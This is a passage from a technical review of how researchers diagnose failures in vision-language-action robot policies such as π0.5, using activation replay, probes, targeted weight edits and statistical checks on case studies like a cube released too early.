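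Other robot researchers have tried smaller edits, like those in the maze study. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first train a probe to read a feature of the robot's behavior, such as which object it handles. They then add a correction to the activations. If the probe's reading is $w^\top x+b$, the smallest correction that changes it to a desired value $c$ is

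$$\delta=\frac{c-(w^\top x+b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that this method changed both π0.5's grasp and its choice of object. The paper also describes work by Swann and colleagues, who steered π0.5's choice of object on a real arm without giving the model an instruction. Swann's group used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

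This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the edit affects which object the robot picks up. But a feature that steers the arm to the red mug could represent the mug's color, its usual place or the movement toward it. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its place in training vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature cannot separate them. They replaced the activations of whole layers instead.

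### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. They recorded a policy's activations $H$ during a successful task A, then had it attempt task B and overwrote its activations at every time step $t$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)}\leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

The main experiment with π0.5 overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 action positions. The rationale was that a policy with a concept of the task should apply it to the current scene, while a policy replaying coordinates should retrace its path from task A.

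At each step, they compared the direction of the resulting movement $a_t$ with the movements in normal runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B)$$

A positive value means that the movement was more like task A. The main override rate excludes near ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05, and gives the share of the remaining steps that favored task A. The treatment of ties makes little difference for π0.5, but a large one for three of the others:

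| Policy | Override without ties (%) | Override with ties (%) | Completed task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The two columns of override rates are not fully comparable. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with ties use the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded movement. Measured on the commanded movement, X-VLA's rate with ties is 39.5%, because 60% of its steps were near ties. SmolVLA's scoring method has no tie band.

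The contrast between 99.6% for π0.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA is also hard to interpret. SmolVLA's figure combines the override rates for patches to its action expert (78.6%) and its backbone (25.6%). The researchers attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its backbone and action expert alternate. But they also replaced only part of each SmolVLA layer's output, which left some of the original information intact.

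The score measures only the direction of movement, so a high override rate does not mean that the robot completed task A. The objects needed for that task were often absent. When the researchers compared the whole path of π0.5's gripper in 338 episodes, the path was closer to task A's in 87.0% of them.

Several controls show that the content of the copied activations matters. Replacing them with random numbers of the same overall size disrupted π0.5, but its movements favored task A only about half the time, as expected by chance. Blending in task A's activations made the movement resemble task A in four of 35 episodes at quarter strength and in 34 of 35 at half strength.

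Another control fits the idea of a stored movement less well. Shuffling the recorded steps lowered the override rate in one test only from 100% to 87.0%. The rate should have fallen further if the movement depended on a fixed sequence. Perhaps many steps of a task point in similar directions, or the score is too easy to satisfy.

### Separating the backbone from the action expert

In SmolVLA, patches to the action expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while patches to the backbone mostly made it stall. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement.

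Their best evidence for the backbone's role comes from an experiment in which they gave π0.5 filler words instead of an instruction and edited the backbone's activations at the positions of those words. The edit shifted the activations along a single direction, computed from the difference between runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler. With this edit at layer 2, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the true instruction, 6 with a random edit of the same size and 2 with an edit computed for a different task. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, so the policy seems to read the instruction in its early layers. Related edits worked for SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not for OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone pathway.

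A signal in the backbone can therefore select a task. But the researchers computed each edit from runs in the same scene, so the signal might represent either an object or one of the movements the policy had learned there. The experiment also doesn't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

The paper tests whether the policy uses information that a probe can read. The researchers found the 20 of 1,024 activations in the action expert's last layer that best distinguished between tasks. When they copied only these from another task, π0.5 still completed its own task every time in three of five task pairs and in 67% of attempts in a fourth. However, copying 15 activations linked to movement also had little effect, so patches this small may be too weak to redirect the policy.

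Grant and colleagues also propose rules for diagnosing failures. A confident reach to the wrong place would suggest a fault in the action expert, and a failure to commit to any movement would suggest one in the backbone. Under the first rule, an arm neatly lifting the blue mug would suggest a fault in the action expert.

The evidence doesn't support that inference. Disrupting the action expert can cause a reach to the wrong place, but so can other faults. In the filler-word experiment, an edit to the backbone was enough to make π0.5 carry out a chosen task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changing what the action expert received from the backbone often made the arm move toward a different object. A fault in the backbone could likewise make the arm reach directly for the blue mug.

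### The gripper that closed on air

Grant and colleagues repeated their experiment on a real robot arm, the UR10e. They trained π0.5 further on seven tabletop tasks and tested it on two of them, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the activations for stacking while asking for the toy task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 rollouts. When they swapped the two tasks, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, the arm also reached for the toy first but diverged after a failed grasp. The arm carried out the unrequested task in none of 49 rollouts without injection and in one of 48 with random activations injected.

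The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 rollouts, the gripper went to the recorded position and closed there, even if the spot was empty. If another block was there, the gripper picked it up instead. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order.

On video, this would look much like a robot lifting the wrong mug. Grant and colleagues infer that VLAs learn coordinate-bound motor programs, meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. They use this to explain why policies often fail when someone moves an object.

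The experiment is weak evidence for that inference because the method nearly guarantees the result. The action expert's last layer determines the corrections that turn π0.5's random starting noise $\epsilon$ into a movement, and the patch overwrote that layer. The corrections were therefore those recorded in task A, whatever the cameras now showed. They add up to the difference between task A's movement $a^A$ and the noise it started from, so the patched run ends with

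$$x_{\text{final}}=\epsilon^B+(a^A-\epsilon^A)$$

If both runs start from the same noise, the result is exactly $a^A$. The paper gives this equation and reports that the replay was exact in simulation when the noise matched. On the real arm, the researchers reused the original noise because the override was weak without it. In the test with moved objects, the robot was in effect replaying recorded actions.

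Replaying a recording of the original policy's reach after someone moved the block would miss the block, whether that policy had located it with cameras or memorized its position. All 50 rollouts are therefore consistent with either policy.

The paper's random-activation control doesn't resolve this, because it shows only that the recorded activations carry a particular movement. The more relevant control is the policy without injection. Given the instruction for the recorded task, it reached the displaced object. The researchers conclude that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected program. That reasonably describes the replay, but the result also shows that the unaltered policy could adjust its reach to the object's new position, as π0.5 did in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*.

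The policies may still depend too heavily on familiar scenes, and the paper's other results, from π0.5 without any patching, are better evidence of this. In a fixed scene, changing the name of the object did not have a statistically significant effect on where the gripper ended up. When told not to do a task, the policy still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts. On one task, it failed all 25 attempts in one range of starting arrangements but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in neighboring ranges. These results suggest that the scene often outweighs the instruction and that some arrangements are particularly hard for the policy. They don't show that it stores absolute coordinates, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the movements could instead depend on positions relative to the scene.

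A more informative experiment would move the object and repeat the patch at successively earlier layers. It should not copy activations at the image positions, because those would bring the old scene into the new run. If the arm went to the object's new position, the copied activations would specify the object, or at least leave the policy free to locate it. If the arm went to the old position, they would already specify a place or a movement. For the robot that lifts the blue mug, the engineer would need to patch at a layer before the activations specify a place or a movement. If the arm then reached for the red mug wherever it stood, the policy could evidently locate and reach for the mug once it had selected the right target.

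## Case studies that trace failures to their cause

Replays, probes and interventions are most informative when researchers apply them to the same failure. Abbas and Seraj (2026) did this with one version of π0.5 in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*. They used 16 of the 120 tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for a simulated robot arm with an external camera and a wrist camera. The policy was trained on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, but not on the RoboLab tasks.

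The researchers sorted the failures into levels, which correspond only loosely to the causes defined for the mugs:

| Label in the study | Example | What the robot does | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language binding | Put the cube then the banana in the bowl | Lets go of the cube before it reaches the bowl | Goal error (instruction misreading) |
| Perception | Stack the yellow block on the red one | Goes first to a Rubik's cube with a yellow face | Open to dispute |
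| Missing competence | Pick up a flat box | Lands its fingers on top of the box | Control error |
| Contact physics | Put the mustard in the left bin | Loses the bottle while carrying it | Control error |
| Gripper commitment | Seven different tasks | Wavers between opening and closing the gripper | Control error, if it is a separate cause at all |

### A cube released too early

When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", π0.5 went for the cube first in 63 of 64 attempts, but only nine of the 64 succeeded. It typically grasped the cube, lifted it a few centimeters and let go well short of the bowl.

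On video, this failure could look like a slipped grasp, and a rater might reasonably write "dropped object". But the log of gripper commands shows that the policy opened the gripper. The policy was also able to put the cube in the bowl, since it succeeded in all 16 attempts when that was the only task.

Abbas and Seraj reran the network on 21 recorded moments when the policy had released the cube too early. They changed only the instruction, keeping the images, the robot's state and the random starting noise the same. The policy still let go in all 21 cases when they used another name for the cube, but in only one to three when they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube, with wordings such as "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl".

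The policy held on to the cube under one wording and let go under another, although the camera images were identical and the arm was in the same position with the cube already in its grip. Neither a poor view of the cube nor poor motor skill can explain this difference. The failure also persisted under other names for the cube, so an unfamiliar noun is an unlikely cause. Abbas and Seraj conclude that the policy took "in the bowl" to apply only to the banana, even while it was holding the cube. This is an instruction misreading in the terms used for the mugs.

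The better wording also raised success in complete rollouts from 13 to 57 of 64 attempts. A replay could not have shown this because it covers only the next chunk of movements, and a policy that holds the cube for another second might still drop it later.

One result fits the explanation less well. The researchers had Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, diagnose the same failure without access to their findings. Claude replayed 16 early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the policy kept hold of the cube in all of them. Claude also changed the instruction to "Put the banana in the bowl" at six moments when the policy was holding the cube. The policy kept hold in five of the six, though it should have let go if linking the bowl to the banana is enough to make it drop the cube. Six moments is a small sample, but the result suggests that the two-step form of the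 original instruction contributes to the failure.

### Copying the effect of a better instruction

The researchers then tried to make the policy respond to the original instruction as it did to the better one by changing the network's weights directly, without further training.

For one layer, let $k$ be the activations that enter part of the layer under the original instruction, and let $v$ be the change in the layer's output that the better wording produces. Both are rows of numbers. The smallest change to the weights that turns $k$ into approximately $v$ is

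$$\Delta W=\frac{k^{\top}v}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

When the same activations occur again, the layer adds $k\,\Delta W=\frac{\lVert k\rVert^2}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda}\,v$ to its output. The constant $\lambda$ limits the size of the change. With one key, the study's setting would make $\lambda$ a thousandth of $\lVert k\rVert^2$, so the layer would add about 99.9% of $v$. Activations at right angles to $k$ would get no change, so the edit should act mainly in situations that resemble the recorded failures.

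The actual edit handled 72 positions at once in each of 17 backbone layers, using averages over six recorded failures. With $K$ and $V$ as the tables of all the $k$ and $v$ rows, the formula becomes

$$\Delta W=K^{\top}(KK^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}V$$

In replays, the edit removed all 21 early releases. Nine moments when the policy was carrying the cube correctly did not change, nor did 19 from the later banana stage. In 128 new starting situations with the original instruction, the number of successes rose from 27 to 106. The edit fixed 81 failures and caused two new ones.

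To check whether any edit of this size would have helped, the researchers applied an equally strong edit to the same layers in random directions. The policy succeeded in nine of 64 attempts with the random edit, compared with 13 with no edit and 50 with the real one.

The random edit is a good control, but the non-random edit's success is not fully independent evidence that the policy misread the instruction. The researchers already knew that the better wording worked, so an accurate copy of its effect should work too, whatever the reason. The edit's success shows that the effect can pass through these layers. The replays are better evidence of a misreading.

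Results on other tasks also suggest that the edit does more than correct one phrase. It raised the success rate for picking up a pair of eyeglasses from 22 to 44 of 64, although that task has no second object to confuse with the first. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the edit strengthens a general signal to keep carrying the held object, but they have not tested this. The success rate for putting the cube to the left of the bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64, while the rate for putting it to the right stayed at zero in 32 attempts.

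### Where the misreading arises

The researchers built the same repair into different parts of the network and tested each version from the same 64 starting situations. Claude Opus had independently written the edit in the last row, which acts only in states that resemble an early release.

| Part of the policy edited | Successes out of 64 | Attempts in which the first chunk closed the gripper |
|---|---|---|
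| None | 5 | 2% |
| Backbone | 55 | 2% |
| Action expert | 20 | 52% |
| Output layer, in all states | 0 | 94% |
| Output layer, only in states like the early releases | 30 | 9% |

The backbone edit worked best and was the only one that also helped with the eyeglasses and with placing the cube to the left of the bowl. Edits farther along tended to affect unrelated decisions, such as closing the gripper before the arm had reached anything. This supports the view that the mistake begins in how the backbone processes the instruction.

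But a repair can help even when it isn't made at the source of the fault. The last edit raised success from 5 to 30 by making the gripper hold on, without changing how the policy processed the instruction. A developer who had tried only that edit might have wrongly blamed the output layer.

More surprisingly, restricting the edit to the image positions in the backbone removed all 21 early releases, while restricting it to the positions of the prompt and the robot's state left 13 of them. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the backbone incorporates the instruction into its representation of the image, which the action expert then uses. This is one of the two routes that Zhang and colleagues described. Someone who looked only at the image positions might therefore have mistaken a misread instruction for a perception error.

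The researchers also found a direction in the image activations that distinguished the cube from the banana and shifted with the wording, as a record of the current target might. Pushing the activations along this direction changed none of the 21 releases, so the correlation did not identify the cause.

### A Rubik's cube with a yellow face

The failure that Abbas and Seraj label "perception" is closer to the case of the two mugs. The policy had to stack a yellow block on a red one and succeeded in 28 of 64 attempts. In 48 of 63 attempts, the arm went first to a nearby Rubik's cube with a yellow face.

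To find out whether the network distinguished the two objects, the researchers measured their separation in its activations with $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). In its standard form,

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average readings for the two objects and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of readings for either one. A value of 0 means that the averages coincide. In the backbone, $d'$ was about 10 to 20. In the action expert, it was only about 2 to 3, against a null value of about 1.7, the separation to expect without a real distinction. The null value can exceed zero because, with so many activations to choose from, some direction will separate almost any two groups by chance.

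If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the averages sorts a fraction $\Phi(d'/2)$ of them correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 10 gives practically perfect sorting. Values of 2 and 3 give about 84% and 93%, which are less impressive given that the null value already gives 80%.

The backbone therefore represented a difference that the action expert barely used. Whether this is a "perception error" depends on whether perception includes delivering the information to the part that generates movement, as with any policy that represents a distinction without using it. Abbas and Seraj use the label to mean only that the arm goes for a similar-looking object, which describes the behavior but doesn't establish its cause.

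Other evidence is ambiguous. In one investigation, the arm still went to the Rubik's cube after the instruction was reworded, even when the new wording named a green block. If the policy had been searching for yellow and had mistaken the cube for the yellow block, naming a different color should have redirected it. This favors a goal error, in which the policy goes to the Rubik's cube whatever the instruction. However, a standard Rubik's cube also has a green face, so a policy searching for green might have gone to it too.

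A second investigation found that random noise in the first action chunks seemed to determine which object the arm approached. This is consistent with the action expert treating the two objects as nearly equivalent, and is evidence against a strong, fixed preference.

The researchers tried three edits to strengthen the signal from the backbone to the action expert. All three edits lowered success from 28 to 21 of 64, and they also suppressed a useful habit of backing away after touching the Rubik's cube. If the weak signal was the only problem, amplifying it cleanly should have helped, but these edits may not have been clean. No wording made the policy choose correctly, so the researchers had no working example to copy. The cause is therefore much less certain than in the dropped-cube case.

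*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines a similar gap in policies that keep going to the original target after the instruction has changed. The researchers probed the activations for the newly requested target and tracked the predicted movement from layer to layer. Naming a different object in the scene changed these predictions more than naming an absent object did. A policy can therefore respond internally to a new request and still move to the original target.

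### A box too wide and a bottle that slips

The flat green box is the clearest failure of skill. The policy never picked it up in 64 attempts. At the usual wrist angle, the box's long side is wider than the gripper's opening, so the fingers landed on top of it. The wrong wrist angle might have come from misjudging the box's shape, a perception error, but the policy still failed when one edit brought the wrist to a suitable angle in all 16 attempts, up from nine. Even when the wrist turned, the policy kept switching between opening and closing the gripper. With another edit, the policy lifted the box 10 to 19 cm off the table in six attempts, but the box slipped every time.

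Like the cube, the mustard bottle ended up on the table, but the gripper commands were different. The policy opened the gripper to release the cube but kept it closed on the bottle, which usually slipped out during the carry. The policy succeeded in 16 of 96 attempts. Grasp height, wrist angle, timing and carrying speed were all poor predictors of which grasps would hold.

Abbas and Seraj call this a failure of contact physics in which the decisions look right. That is fair for the decisions they measured, but gripping the bottle by its narrow cap may have been the policy's mistake, since a grip on the body might have held.

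The same task also had a language failure, which the slipping partly concealed. The instruction was to use the left bin, but the arm carried the bottle to the right in 14 of 32 attempts and to the left in 13. In replays with the word "right", 27 of 32 carries went right and none went left. With the word "left", only eight went left and 16 went right. After an edit strengthened the response to "left", 30 of 32 carries in full rollouts went the correct way. Success in new situations rose only from eight to 11 of 64, because the bottle still slipped. Someone who judged the diagnosis by the success rate alone would have rejected it, even though the edit had corrected the direction.

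### How much the results vary by chance

All these findings come from one set of weights in one simulator, and the more detailed comparison of edit locations covers only one task and one rewording. No independent rater checked the failure labels, which are based on movements, camera frames and activations that the AI models doing the editing had examined. Claude Opus traced the early release to the wording without seeing the first diagnosis, but the sessions that built the original edit also used Claude Opus, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated investigators.

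RoboLab's automatic labels also over-count cases where the robot touches the wrong object first, according to an earlier audit. In a first survey of the cube-and-banana task, eight of 14 failures had this label. The closer study found that the arm went for the cube first in 63 of 64 attempts. Those were different attempts, but the contrast shows how the label could have made it look as if the policy chose the wrong object when it had chosen correctly and then let go.

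The other difficulty is chance variation. The researchers compared policies in pairs of runs that shared a starting situation and random seed. When they ran an unchanged policy twice, about a third of the pairs still had different outcomes. In a task with a box of butter, the same weights succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts the first time and 8 of 16 the second. They suspect the cause is small differences in the simulation that grow while the robot carries out each chunk.

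Pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail provide no evidence of a difference between them. If $q$ is the share of pairs with different outcomes and $n$ is the number of pairs, the smallest change in the success rate that a study can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min}\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With $q=0.3$ and $n=64$, the smallest detectable change is $2.8\times\sqrt{0.3/64}\approx0.19$, or 19 percentage points. It is about 38 points with 16 pairs and still about 10 with 256, because halving the detectable change takes four times as many pairs.

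Success with the dropped cube improved by about 62 points over 128 pairs, far more than this kind of noise would explain. Success fell by about 11 points over 64 pairs with the three edits for the Rubik's cube, a drop too small to show that the edits did harm. But their uncertainty ranges make a gain of more than about six points unlikely.

The "gripper commitment" label shows how noise can suggest a cause. In a companion study, the researchers let the gripper close at a lower threshold, and success at stacking rose from 23 to 36 of 64, but an unchanged policy in the same study also rose from 26 to 35 when rerun. Without that rerun, the gain looked like evidence that the policy had learned the task but did not close the gripper readily enough. When the researchers built a similar shift into the network and tested it on seven tasks, the original and edited policies each succeeded in 117 of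 240 attempts, because the edit fixed 37 failures but caused as many new ones.

Replays avoid most of this variation, so 21 replayed decisions can reveal more about the effect of a word than 21 full rollouts.

### Systems that record which object they chose

Much of this work was necessary because π0.5 does not output a record of its chosen target. Some systems do, including the one in *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which surrounds an existing VLA with programs that interpret the instruction, choose a target and monitor progress. An object detector proposes candidates, and a vision-language model picks one if the choice is unclear. The system stores the choice and adds it to the policy's instruction.

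In one FIT-MAC failure, the robot had to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box. The detector found the candidate bowls, but the vision-language model chose the one next to a ramekin, and the robot grasped it. In another, the model chose the correct bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to pick it up. An engineer can tell from the stored target that the first failure began with the model's choice and the second with the grasp.

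It is unclear from the record why the model chose the wrong bowl. It may have misidentified which bowl was closer to the cookie box, which would be a perception error, or misinterpreted the instruction. Asking the model to point out the cookie box, and then the bowl beside it, could help distinguish these causes.

FIT-MAC's automatic diagnosis can also miss goal and perception errors inside the policy. It first checks whether the stored target is uncertain or inconsistent with the scene. If not, it looks for stalled or overlong movements and attributes them to picking or placing. In one recorded rollout, the system had stored the correct bowl with a confidence of 0.95, but the policy approached the wrong object. The system classified this as an "execution failure" because the stored target was correct, but the policy could equally have made a goal error or a perception error.

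Even with the right target chosen, the policy often failed to act on it. FIT-MAC includes a simple programmed controller that can take over grasping and placing. On changed requests in LIBERO's object-picking tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the full system, but in only 8% when the controller was removed and the programs that choose the target were kept. In LIBERO tasks that describe objects by their position, removing the controller raised success from 25% to 47%, so the policy could sometimes act on the target by itself, and the controller sometimes interfered.

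In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, a vision-language model selects the relevant objects before the policy acts, and the system removes everything else from the images. The edited images therefore show which objects were selected. The policy receives depth maps of what remains. In most of the reported failures, the images were correct but the robot's grasp slipped or it collided with something, which points to a control error.

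A rarer failure looked similar but had a different cause. A mayonnaise bottle partly hid the requested mustard bottle from the main camera, and the system treated the two as one object. The policy moved the gripper imprecisely and knocked it against the mustard. On video, this looks like a clumsy reach for the right bottle, but the processed image shows a perception error, even though the wrist camera still located the mustard correctly.

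With four distractors on the table, the approach also raised π0's success rate from about 5% with ordinary images to 85% with processed ones. But this improvement doesn't show why π0 failed with ordinary images, because removing distractors can help whether or not a policy can tell the objects apart.

Researchers can sort the failures of an end-to-end policy in a similar way, but they have to infer the causes from its behavior. In one test in *APT*, π0.5 failed all 20 attempts at multi-step tasks. *APT* attributes 12 of the failures to doing the wrong task, eight to misidentifying something within the right task, and none to execution. Because the policy has no stored target to inspect, those eight could have come from misread words or misperceived objects.

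A readable intermediate step in an end-to-end policy would help diagnose failures only if the policy's movements depend on it. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with policies that write out their reasoning before they move. They swapped the names of objects in that text, which did the most damage in tasks where only the language determines the goal. In other tasks, the scene may be enough to guide the arm even if the text names the wrong object. An engineer who reads "pick up the red mug" in such a text should therefore change "red" to "blue" and see whether the arm changes course before treating the text as a record of the policy's target.
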